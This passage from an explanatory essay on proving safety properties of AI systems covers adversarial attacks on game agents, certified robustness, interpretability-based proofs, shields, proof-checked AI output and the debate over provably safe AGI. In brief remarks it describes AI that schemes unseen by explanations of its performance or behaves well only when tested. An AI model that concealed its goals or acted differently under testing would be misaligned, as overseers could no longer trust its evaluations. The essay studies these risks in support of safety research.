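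The decline fits both explanations, but the cannon rushes on Battle.net favour the second.

Training time makes the problem worse. *TStarBot-X*, a smaller version of the league described in 2020, would have needed more than ten days for a single exploiter training period of the original length. Its developers also found that favouring difficult opponents was not enough to produce robust or novel strategies, and they added other kinds of exploiter.

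The 2023 method, called ROA-Star, has each new exploiter practise one build order (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units) until its next reset. Some exploiters start from the current main agent and practise one of its most successful build orders, to find weaknesses in how it controls individual fights. Others start from the imitation network and learn build orders that the main agent carries out badly, to find weaknesses in its strategy. ROA-Star also trains its agents to predict what the opponent is hiding, and rewards them for scouting that improves the prediction.

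ROA-Star then played four professionals, with both sides using Protoss:

| Opponent | Rank among Protoss professionals | ROA-Star's wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| herO | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Jieshi | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12 | 8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10 | 10 |

A series of 20 games tests exploitation better than anonymous games do, because it gives a professional time to learn an agent's habits. Huang and colleagues describe ROA-Star as superhuman, but its 35 wins in 65 games are consistent with a true win rate of about 42% to 66%. None of the four professionals won more than half of their games, so the results do not show that ROA-Star is exploitable, though a trained attacker might still be able to exploit it.

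### Fresh attackers in Street Fighter

Training an adversarial policy against a finished agent tests it more directly. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) did this in *FightLadder* for Street Fighter II, a much smaller game than StarCraft, in which two characters fight on one screen. They trained agents with five methods, including a version of AlphaStar's league, and tested the highest-rated agent from each. Both players used the same character, so perfect play should give each about half the wins.

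| Training method | Highest Elo (left / right side of the screen) | New attacker's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| League | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Independent learning | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent learning at two speeds | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |

On the left side, the league agent was rated 600 points higher than the agent trained by independent learning, but an attacker beat it almost as often. People also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and using low kicks at the right moments.

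These win rates do not apply to AlphaStar, because the Street Fighter league was much smaller, its agents saw only the screen's pixels, and they had no human games to imitate. The experiment does show that league training alone does not make an agent hard to exploit, even in a game far simpler than StarCraft.

Two of these methods also have mathematical guarantees. In *fictitious self-play*, an agent repeatedly learns a best response to an even mixture of all its past policies. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture approaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Constantinos Daskalakis and two colleagues proved a related result in 2020 for two players who learn independently, one much more slowly than the other.

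Such theorems concern idealised training, so they do not give trained networks a provable defence against adversarial policies. Fictitious self-play needs sufficiently accurate best responses, and its guarantee covers the mixture of policies, whereas the attackers in *FightLadder* faced one network. The 2020 result covers games with a limited number of situations, each with its own adjustable probabilities, but a neural network shares its weights across all situations. The attackers' win rates of 90% to 100% do not contradict the theorems, because the trained networks do not meet their conditions.

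### Certificates for teams of agents

Nobody appears to have published a theorem or model-checking result about how a trained agent plays the full game of StarCraft. The closest work is on small teams of cooperating agents. Researchers often train such teams on short StarCraft battles, where each agent controls one unit and there is no economy to run.

In *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) certify teams trained with QMIX and VDN, two common methods in this field. The property they certify is that an agent's action should stay the same if someone slightly alters the numbers it observes. This resembles local robustness for an image classifier. Their experiments used teams of two and four agents in two environments.

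The method does not analyse the network's layers. It adds random noise to an agent's observation many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and makes the agent take the action that comes up most often. If that action has a probability of at least *a* and the next most common has a probability of at most *b*, no change smaller than this distance can alter the choice:

distance = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b))

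Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.1, *a* = 90% and *b* = 10%, the distance is about 0.13.

Because *a* and *b* come from sampling, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and these chances add up. Four agents over 100 steps need 400 certificates. If the tests are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong could reach about 33%. Mu and colleagues use a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false certificates and accounts for each agent's importance to the team. The bound for a step covers only the agents that pass the test. A tree search then computes a lower bound on the team's reward under small disturbances.

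For a team in a StarCraft battle, such a certificate would show, with a stated confidence, that small errors in what the agents observe do not change their actions or reduce their reward below some level. It would not show that the team wins against every enemy tactic, because legal moves such as building turrets beside a base change the game state itself, and by far more than the certified distance.

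### Why poker allowed an upper bound

An upper bound on exploitability is possible even in a game with hidden information. In 2015 Michael Bowling and three colleagues published one for heads-up limit hold'em, a form of poker for two players with fixed bet sizes. Their program's strategy loses at most about 0.001 big blinds per hand on average to the best possible opponent, where a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. Someone who played the best counter-strategy for twelve hours a day over 70 years could not be statistically confident of being ahead.

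They could calculate this because the strategy is a table that gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. Once the strategy is fixed, finding the best response is a problem for one player:

1. For each situation the opponent can face, use the table to work out how likely each of the program's possible hands is, given its bets so far.
2. Start from the ends of the hands and work backward, choosing the opponent's action with the best average result each time.
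3. The average result at the start, compared with the result under perfect play, gives the exploitability.

The calculation covers every opponent without playing a hand against any of them. Like any ordinary computation, it depends on a correct program and careful rounding, but not on an attacker's skill.

Limit hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or about 1.4 × 10¹³ if equivalent suits are treated as the same. Bowling and colleagues could go through them all on a large computer cluster. AlphaStar has 10²⁶ choices at a single step, about 300 billion times the larger hold'em figure, and its next action depends on everything it has observed since the game began. The same calculation for AlphaStar would require running its network on every possible game history.

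## Proving something smaller than the whole network

Exact calculations like the one for limit hold'em are not feasible for a network like AlphaStar's, so researchers who want guarantees about learned systems have tried to prove less. They can work out how a network does its task and use that explanation to shorten the proof. They can check each action the network proposes, without proving anything about the network itself. Or they can have an AI write an ordinary program, together with a proof that the program is correct.

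### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Running a network on every input proves exactly how often it is right, but for most networks this would take far too long. *Mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a trained network's weights perform its task, may offer a shortcut. For example, if a network ignores part of its input, a verifier can confirm this from the weights, then run the network on only one input from each group that differs only in that part.

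Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting weights. On average, they answered 99.92% of inputs correctly.

Each network has a single layer with one attention head, and it finds the largest number in two steps:

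1. It gives each input number a share of its attention. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share, relative to the others, by about 3.4.
2. It copies the input numbers to the output in proportion to their shares, so the largest number usually gets the highest score.

With the inputs 12, 30, 7 and 40, almost all the attention goes to the 40. With 39, 39, 39 and 40, the 40 gets only about 53%, which leaves much less room for error.

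One of the proofs relies on the fact that attention computes a weighted average. In the input (17, 9, 40, 23), the last number has a special role because the network gives its answer at that position. Roughly, if the network answers 40 for both (17, 17, 40, 23) and (9, 9, 40, 23), then it also answers 40 for (17, 9, 40, 23). The verifier therefore only has to consider the largest number, the last number and one other, which gives at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations, with a few arrangements of each.

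Shorter proofs cover only two numbers at a time and use worst-case values for the rest, which can make the bound very loose. Suppose one part of a score is 10y and another is z − 10y, where y and z are each 0 or 1. The total is z, which is never negative. But a verifier that minimizes each part separately uses y = 0 in the first and y = 1 in the second, so it gets 0 and −10, for a bound of −10. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this error by moving the second part's average over z, which is ½ − 10y, into the first part. The first part is then always ½ and the second is at least −½, so the bound is 0, the true minimum.

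| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without moving averages | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Both proofs cover all possible inputs, unlike proofs of local robustness. But the task is tiny. The researchers limited each input to four numbers because running every possible input would have been infeasible with more.

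*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the method to 100 networks that learned to combine two reorderings of five objects. The verifier builds an idealised network that follows the researchers' explanation exactly. Because the task is symmetric, the verifier can check this idealised network in a single pass. It then calculates how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. For example, if the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network also gives the right answer.

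This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. For about half the networks, the verifier proved an accuracy near 100%. For the rest, it proved only that accuracy was at least 0%, although those networks were also right almost every time. The researchers found that many of these networks did not work the way they had described. A wrong explanation cannot produce a false theorem, because the verifier checks the explanation against the network's weights.

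The method can therefore also test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats a short proof and a tight bound as competing goals, and counts an explanation as good if it improves the trade-off between them.

### Why small errors ruin long proofs

An explanation of a network is rarely exact, and a proof based on it has to account for what the explanation leaves out. In the networks that find the largest number, one simple pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next. This pattern comes from multiplying several tables of weights. When Gross and colleagues approximated each table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound became orders of magnitude too large for the proof to be useful.

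The sum of 100 random errors, each +1 or −1, is typically about 10 in size. Unless a proof shows why the errors partly cancel, it has to allow for a sum as large as 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason for the cancellation.

They also had to write their proofs by hand for one particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this with a *crosscoder*, a second network that learns to describe the first network's internal values at many layers with a single list of features. The proof follows the error in this description from layer to layer. If a layer can magnify a difference by up to K times, then:

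error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + error the layer adds

With K = 2 and 0.01 added at each layer, the bound is about 10 after ten layers and more than 10,000 after twenty. For a small language model that writes stories, the method gives informative bounds within single layers of one type, but not for the whole model.

Part of the added error arises when several features affect the same neuron. The researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for this, which raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% with almost no loss in the description's accuracy. This reduces one source of error, but the bounds for the full model are still too loose to be informative.

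### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that giving up worst-case guarantees may be one way round these accumulating errors. The Alignment Research Center, a funder of their work, is developing *heuristic arguments*, which estimate a network's behaviour from its structure without proving the estimate correct.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI whose output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each of which holds one time in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold together with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure this probability, but measuring the conditions separately would take about three million.

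The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent, which could make it dangerously low. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A proof would have to rule this out, but a heuristic argument assumes independence until someone explains why the conditions are linked.

The organisation's main conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*. Roughly, the conjecture is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing does in the same time. The explanation doesn't have to be understandable to people. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which has no formal definition yet but roughly means that it may not assume untested inputs behave like tested ones.

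Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs and its known structure suggests an average output of 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Random testing would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the known structure links those 100 results to the outputs on other inputs. This makes the mechanistic estimate less likely to be wrong about a network that behaves well only on the inputs testers are likely to try. However, if the network always outputs 1, the estimate stays badly wrong until someone explains why.

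So far the best results are for simple networks. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an algorithm that passes a statistical summary of the inputs through the layers of a network with random weights. On average, it estimates the output more efficiently than random testing. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on rare outputs, also reports that methods using a network's internals beat naive sampling.

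Trained networks are harder because training puts structure into the weights, and the estimator has to be given information about that structure. According to the same overview, the organisation does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this problem and has no precise definition of the behaviour to reward.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also objects that an explanation of limited length has to leave something out. If an AI is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own, this may not affect its performance in training, so a method that explains only what matters for performance could miss the scheming.

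### Checking actions with a shield

A *shield* is a program that blocks any action that could break a safety rule. It works with any network, because the proof concerns only the shield and the environment model. Mohammed Alshiekh and five colleagues described shields for reinforcement learning in a 2018 paper. For a rule such as "never get caught", a program can compute the shield as follows:

1. Start with every situation in the model that does not break the rule.
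2. Remove any situation in which every available action could lead outside the set.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.
4. In each situation that remains, allow only the actions that are certain to stay in the set.

If the starting situation is still in the set, the agent always has at least one allowed action and never breaks the rule. The procedure resembles the inward search for an invariant, but it works whichever allowed action the agent chooses.

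In the video game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze and eats dots while ghosts chase him. In a simplified version, Pac-Man and one ghost take turns moving one square in a maze that consists of a large loop with a dead-end corridor. Pac-Man can always stay ahead of the ghost on the loop, but in the corridor the ghost can trap him by reaching the entrance before he gets out.

When it is Pac-Man's turn, let *d* be Pac-Man's distance into the corridor and *g* the ghost's distance from the entrance, both in squares. The computation keeps the corridor positions in which *g* is greater than *d*, since Pac-Man can then get out in time. Suppose a dot lies two squares inside and the ghost is four squares from the entrance. The shield allows Pac-Man's first step because the worst outcome is *d* = 1 and *g* = 3. If the ghost approaches, the shield blocks the second step because it could lead to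 *d* = 2 and *g* = 2.

The ghost never catches Pac-Man in this game, whatever the network proposes. But Pac-Man could circle the loop forever without eating a dot, because the rule does not require him to score. The guarantee fails if the ghost can move two squares at once, since the model does not include such moves.

In a 2020 paper, Nils Jansen and four colleagues built a shield for Pac-Man with several ghosts. They fitted a model of the ghosts' partly random behaviour to observations. For each decision, a model checker calculated the probability that a ghost would catch Pac-Man within a limited number of steps. A shield that allowed only the safest action could keep Pac-Man from making progress, so theirs blocked only actions that were much riskier than the safest one. Agents with the shield needed orders of magnitude fewer games to learn. However, the calculated risks are only as accurate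 as the fitted model, and they don't include anything that happens after those steps.

Finding the set of safe situations takes the most computation. In a maze with 100 squares, Pac-Man and four ghosts have up to 100⁵ arrangements, or ten billion. Tracking whether each of 100 dots has been eaten multiplies that number by 2¹⁰⁰. A shield against ghosts can ignore the dots, because they do not affect whether a ghost catches Pac-Man.

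For some rules, no such simplification is known. A shield that stopped a Go program from ever turning a won position into a lost one would need the result of every position the program could reach, and computing those results would amount to solving the game.

The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early worked like a simple shield. It did nothing against the ring attack, because it allowed every move KataGo made there.

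### Programs that come with proofs

In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed *proof-carrying code*. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys the recipient's rules, and the recipient verifies the proof with a small checker before running the program. The recipient does not have to trust the supplier, because an invalid proof fails the check. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one is usually quick. An unverified AI can therefore do the search, as long as the checker is sound.

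AI systems have become much better at this. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) describe EasyProver, which uses Anthropic's Fable 5 language model without further training. The model splits a problem among copies of itself, each of which tries a different approach or proves an intermediate result. The hardest proofs used more than 300 copies. Lean, a proof assistant, checks every result.

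| Benchmark | Tasks attempted | Proved or disproved |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | 189 |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 77 |
| NTP4VC | 600 | 597 |
| CLEVER, tasks that work in the current version of Lean | 143 | 113 |
| New test on translated programs | 1,997 | 1,054 |

The best result in the 2025 paper that introduced VERINA was 4.9%, from a single attempt per task. The 4.9% counts only proofs, while EasyProver also gets credit for showing that a statement is false and uses far more computation. Even with these differences, EasyProver's improvement is very large.

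Ganguly and colleagues created the test in the last row because the older benchmarks had become too easy. An AI wrote solutions to programming puzzles in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translated them into Lean. A second AI agent wrote statements about the translated programs, and EasyProver had 30 minutes to prove or disprove each one.

Such proofs must cover details that mathematicians can usually ignore, such as whether a number becomes too large for the space allotted to it or a loop reads past the end of a list. EasyProver proved 67% of the statements about easy puzzles and 38% about hard ones. It left 943 statements unresolved, some of which may be false. The proofs can also be long. One 55-line program needed a 1,167-line proof file, though the median file had 104 lines.

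These theorems are about the Lean translation. Ganguly and colleagues checked that each translation gave the same outputs as the Rust program on a set of test inputs, which is evidence, but not proof, that the two agree.

Ganguly and colleagues also report that EasyProver proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university-level mathematics competition problems, and all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The language model may have seen informal solutions to some of these problems in training, but that would not make any proof wrong, because Lean checked them all.

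An AI could also attach a proof to a single proposed action, as the commenter on MuZero suggested. On a small Go board, for example, a program could submit its move with a complete tree of replies showing that the move wins. A checker could confirm this without analyzing how the network chose the move.

A system that needs a proof for each action must also have a safe default for when there is no proof. On the full Go board, nobody can produce a proof tree for an opening move, so the checker would reject every opening, and passing by default could lose the game. A factory machine can often stop safely until a proof is found, but an aircraft can't stop in flight.

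### A proof still needs the right statement

One theorem proved in the new test is about a program that sorts the numbers in even positions upward and those in odd positions downward. It guarantees only that the program always finishes without an error and returns a list of the same length. It doesn't cover sorting, so a program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it.

A better specification would say that the numbers in each set of positions are in the required order. It also has to say that the output contains the same numbers as the input, because otherwise a program that returned only zeros would satisfy it. The last requirement is that numbers from even positions stay in even positions, and likewise for odd ones.

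Faster proof search does not remove this work, because a proof assistant can settle only whether a system meets its specification. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, calls this *verification* and distinguishes it from *validation*, which means checking whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs.

An AI that searches for proofs may make the second problem worse, because it can weaken the statement it is supposed to prove. Ganguly and colleagues prevent this by fixing each statement before the search begins, and they reject proofs that contain gaps or unapproved assumptions. But a language model wrote the statements too, so someone still has to check that they express what people want.

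### Skills that may have no short program

A verified program can replace a network only if someone can write a program with the same skill. For simple skills, it may be possible to extract one from the network. In a 2024 paper, Eric Michaud and colleagues automatically turned small recurrent networks into short programs for 32 of 62 simple computing tasks. The Pong player with 31 decision nodes was also extracted from a network.

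A short program may not exist. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, so there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ ways to assign a yes or no answer to every combination. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs are shorter than a million bits, so almost all of these assignments need a program nearly as long as a complete list of the answers.

Many of a network's skills probably have shorter descriptions than this, because networks do not learn random lists of answers. But those descriptions may still be too long or too irregular for anyone to find. Berzack and Katz note that even for standard Connect Four, nobody knows humanly understandable rules that always win for the first player. The known perfect players rely on brute-force search.

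The Alignment Research Center points out that a short program can in principle specify the whole AlphaZero network, because it only has to contain the rules of the games, the training algorithm and the random seed. But getting the network from this program would require repeating the entire training, and would reveal nothing more about how the network chooses its moves.

### Proving only the critical parts

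Supporters of formal verification reply that most of a system does not need a proof. They would verify only the parts whose failure could cause serious harm, and design the system so that the other parts cannot interfere with them.

Conventional software offers a good precedent. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. Its roughly 8,700 lines of C needed about 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work, including building the tools. Later proofs showed that seL4 can keep programs from reading or changing each other's data. An unverified AI could therefore run on the same computer as a verified safety controller without being able to alter it, if the hardware works as the proof assumes. If AI systems can write more of these proofs, people could verify a larger share of critical software.

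Verifying one small component instead of the whole network works best when a dangerous action has to pass through that component and the safety rule is simple. Suppose an AI controls a drug pump. A verified limiter can guarantee that the pump never delivers more than a set amount per hour, whatever the AI requests. It cannot guarantee that the patient gets enough of the drug or that the limit is right for that patient, because proving either would require a model of the patient.

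In some systems, the critical part may be most of the system. Wang and colleagues could use a separate rule to control when KataGo passes because passing is a single, identifiable action. But the ring attack exploited how KataGo evaluates which groups of stones will survive, which affects almost every move it makes.

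## Why general AI lacks the exact rules that games supply

A proof about a Go program can in principle cover every opponent, because the rules define every legal move. An AI agent that writes software, trades or runs a laboratory has no such rules. Its surroundings include people, other programs and physical processes, and somebody has to describe the relevant ones mathematically before proving anything about the agent. Supporters of formal verification think people can describe enough of the world to restrain even a very capable AI. Their critics think most of the difficulty lies in writing this description.

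### What no intelligence can do

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only path to an AGI that people can be sure of controlling. Its main point is that no AGI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. An AGI may outwit everyone who tries to contain it, but it cannot find two odd numbers whose sum is odd. Likewise, if engineers proved that a machine can never act without authorisation, an AGI could not make it do so.

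The argument, like proof-carrying code, relies on proofs being easy to check. Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, has a checker that is only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore accept designs and actions from an AI they do not trust, as long as each one came with a valid proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro would put such checks throughout the world's infrastructure. In one of their examples, terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under their proposal, the DNA synthesiser, the drones and the chips that run the AGI would each work only with a proof of safety. They expect that the verified programs will generally not be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful knowledge, which AI tools would then turn into ordinary code with proofs.

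They add that if no proof of safety exists, a malicious AGI will very likely find a weakness. KataGo gives this some support, since its weakness against rings of stones hardly affected its results until somebody trained an attacker to exploit it.

However, "provably impossible" always means impossible under certain assumptions. An AGI may be able to make one of those assumptions false, even though it cannot make the theorem false. Omohundro himself gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly reads the same memory cells until bits flip in neighbouring cells. A proof about software usually assumes that memory keeps whatever the software stores there, so it does not cover this attack. Omohundro proposes extending the proof to the electrical behaviour of the chip. That would deal with Rowhammer, but the larger proof would rest on assumptions of its own.

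### A scale of guarantees

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, published a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts: a world model (their term for an environment model), a safety specification and a verifier. The framework grades each part, roughly as follows:

| Part | Low on the scale | High on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| World model | No explicit model, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to follow from the basic laws of physics |
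| Specification | None, or one learned from human judgements | A complete statement of what people want in every context |
| Verifier | No numerical guarantee | A formal proof that a separate program can check |

A system can rank high on one scale and low on another. For example, a flawless proof about an unreliable simulator gives little assurance about the real world.

The guarantee may also be a limit on risk instead of a promise that nothing will go wrong. In the notation used earlier for exploitability, it could take this form:

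max over σ of P(harm, if the AI follows π and everyone else follows σ) ≤ ε

Here π is the AI's policy, σ ranges over everything that other people and programs might do, and ε is the risk that people accept. The maximum matters because an attacker can choose when and how to strike. If a safeguard fails in 1% of independent attempts, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through. The rules of Go determine what σ can include, but outside games someone has to decide which actions to include, and the proof does not cover the actions they leave out.

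Dalrymple and colleagues prefer such bounds to testing because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. An AI might also recognise when people are testing it and behave well only then.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only with a *gatekeeper*, a verified component that checks the AI's proposals before they take effect.

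ARIA has since changed the plan. Nora Ammann (2026) gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis. First, AI advanced faster than ARIA had expected. ARIA therefore moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have funded none of the applicants for the training work, because he expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon anyway. EasyProver's results suggest that he was right about proof search, since EasyProver relies on a general language model without further training.

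Second, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The projects' targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

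The planned tools include a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physics, chance and neural networks, and a database that accepts certain changes only with a valid proof. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proof work, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme also funds better ways for people to review them.

The programme runs until the end of 2027. So far, ARIA has mainly announced plans, funding and projects, and no general AI system appears to be operating behind one of its gatekeepers. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from others after the programme ends. The new plan is narrower than the old one, because proving that an Android component is secure does not require a proof about the AI that helped write it.

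### No complete rules for biology or society

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs require systems of symbols with complete rules, which biology lacks. He argues that scientists would have to simulate a human body for years to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single, deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

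Society is at least as hard to model. A chatbot's answer might end up in a private email or a political speech, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context. Nobody could list in advance all the people whose beliefs a model would have to predict.

Omohundro replied that physicists already know the basic laws behind everyday life. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that current theories account for everything people ordinarily experience, which excludes extremes such as black holes and the early universe. Others in the discussion answered that knowing these laws is very different from being able to calculate with them. One thought that an expert who knew only quantum field theory could not predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. The same difficulty arises in Go, where the rules are exact and fit on a page, but nobody can prove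 which player wins on the full board with perfect play.

Omohundro's better reply is that his proposal does not need a simulated body. He says that he and Tegmark mainly want proofs for more mundane things, such as software that attackers cannot break into and devices that obey fixed rules. He accepts that social effects are harder, but thinks a gatekeeper could still enforce precise, coarse limits. In the original proposal, for instance, an account could post only with proof that a human runs it. That would restrict large numbers of bots, but people who passed the check could still mislead others.

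A software developer in the same discussion distinguished between proving that a program is secure and proving that it is harmless to everything else. Engineers prove security by specifying what the program should do and showing that no input can make it do anything else. To prove harmlessness, they would also need to know everything the program might affect. For example, they would have to rule out that an apparently innocent series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet, and nobody has a list of all such servers and their bugs. Living things are much harder to describe than computers, which follow exact rules.

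### What a proof of "harmless" DNA would need

DNA synthesisers make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that these machines should not operate without a proof of safety, and that an AI for biochemical design should produce only designs that are provably safe for humans.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing tool, takes this to mean a proof that each DNA sequence is harmless. He estimates that this would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Written out, the property might be:

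for every sequence *s*, person *p* and use *u*: if the machine makes *s*, then *u* does not harm *p*

The definition is also a problem because it rules out useful DNA. The gene for human insulin lets manufacturers make a medicine that keeps people with diabetes alive, but an overdose of insulin can kill. Under this definition, the machine could not make the gene, because at least one use of it harms someone. A workable specification would have to define which uses count, how much risk is acceptable and how to weigh it against the benefits. It would also need a model of how the DNA's products behave in bodies of different ages and states of health, and whether they can spread from person to person.

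Omohundro says this was never the proposal. He wants a biosafety board to approve sequences and the machine to make nothing else:

for every sequence *s*: if the machine makes *s*, then *s* is on the approved list

Engineers could plausibly prove this for the machine's software. The proof only has to show that every route to the synthesis step passes through a correct check of the list. It doesn't have to examine each possible sequence, of which there are 4²⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, even at a length of only 200 letters.

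The board now has to make the biological judgement. If the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it and the theorem will still be true. The board would also have to consider whether several approved pieces could be dangerous when joined. Researchers who need a new sequence would have to wait for approval.

The hardware needs protection too, since an attacker might bypass the software. Omohundro would have the board sign each approved sequence cryptographically, and would store the machine's keys in a chip that erases them when it detects tampering. He notes that much of cryptography relies on unproved mathematical assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers is hard. The guarantee would therefore depend on the board, the tamper sensors and the cryptography as well as on the proof about the software.

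Even with these conditions, a machine restricted to the approved list would be much better than one that makes whatever its user asks for. The list is useful because it replaces "harmless" with a property that a machine can check.

### Missing data about the starting point

Even a perfect model needs data about the present state of whatever it models. Dickson gives the example of a map of about a millionth of a human brain, which scientists at Google finished in 2024. The map took up 1,400 terabytes, so a map of a whole brain would take up about 1.4 billion terabytes. Dickson doubts that anyone will soon have the data for a precise model of one person, let alone of everybody an AI might affect.

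Omohundro does not seem to have answered this objection directly. The closest reply is a comment, apparently his, about a weight on a spring. Its motion follows this equation, where *m* is the mass, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from the resting point:

m × acceleration = −k × x

To predict where the weight will be in an hour, someone must know its exact position and speed now. But the total energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², where *v* is the speed, never changes. Because ½mv² cannot be negative, the weight can never move further than this from the resting point:

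distance ≤ √(2E/k)

If *k* is 2 newtons per metre and the energy is at most 9 joules, the weight always stays within 3 metres. To prove this, all we need to know about the start is a rough upper limit on the energy.

This is an invariant, like the 2-metre band that kept the drone near its line. Finding an invariant for a system answers Dickson's objection for that system. Another commenter thought it highly unlikely that complex cognitive systems built from neural networks have such neat simplifications. The evidence so far supports that doubt, because the invariants researchers have found are for learned controllers with only a few variables, or for larger systems with a special structure such as monotonicity. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for a person's beliefs or an economy.

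### When the world does not match the model

Dickson's third objection is that a proof about a model does not carry over to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof concerned bugs in the software and did not cover the landing or a faulty transistor in the computer.

About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If these figures applied to a new mission, perfect software would reduce its chance of failure from about 50% to about 40%. That improvement would be well worth having, but the mission could still easily fail.

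Omohundro answered with the example of bridges, which engineers build from models whose limits they know, and most of which stand for decades. If an AI designed a bridge, a proof assistant could check that the design follows all the engineers' rules, so nobody would have to trust the AI. A critic replied that these rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could probably design a faulty bridge that obeyed every rule. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and argued that formal models should therefore include the adversary's possible actions.

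The two also discussed the container ship that lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in 2024. Another participant observed that safe operation requires a good design, managers who keep its safety features, builders who follow it, crews who maintain the ship and no unforeseen events. A proof about the design helps mainly with the first of these. Omohundro wants proofs to limit the probability of physical failures and the damage they cause, but does not claim that proofs can prevent them. He expects robots and detailed digital records to make manufacture and maintenance easier to check.

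Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a machine is the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden extra circuit. Someone using a chatbot on a distant server cannot inspect the machine at all. Omohundro again proposes tamper-sensing hardware, with records of where each component came from. Ammann's thesis lists the same question among the programme's open challenges.

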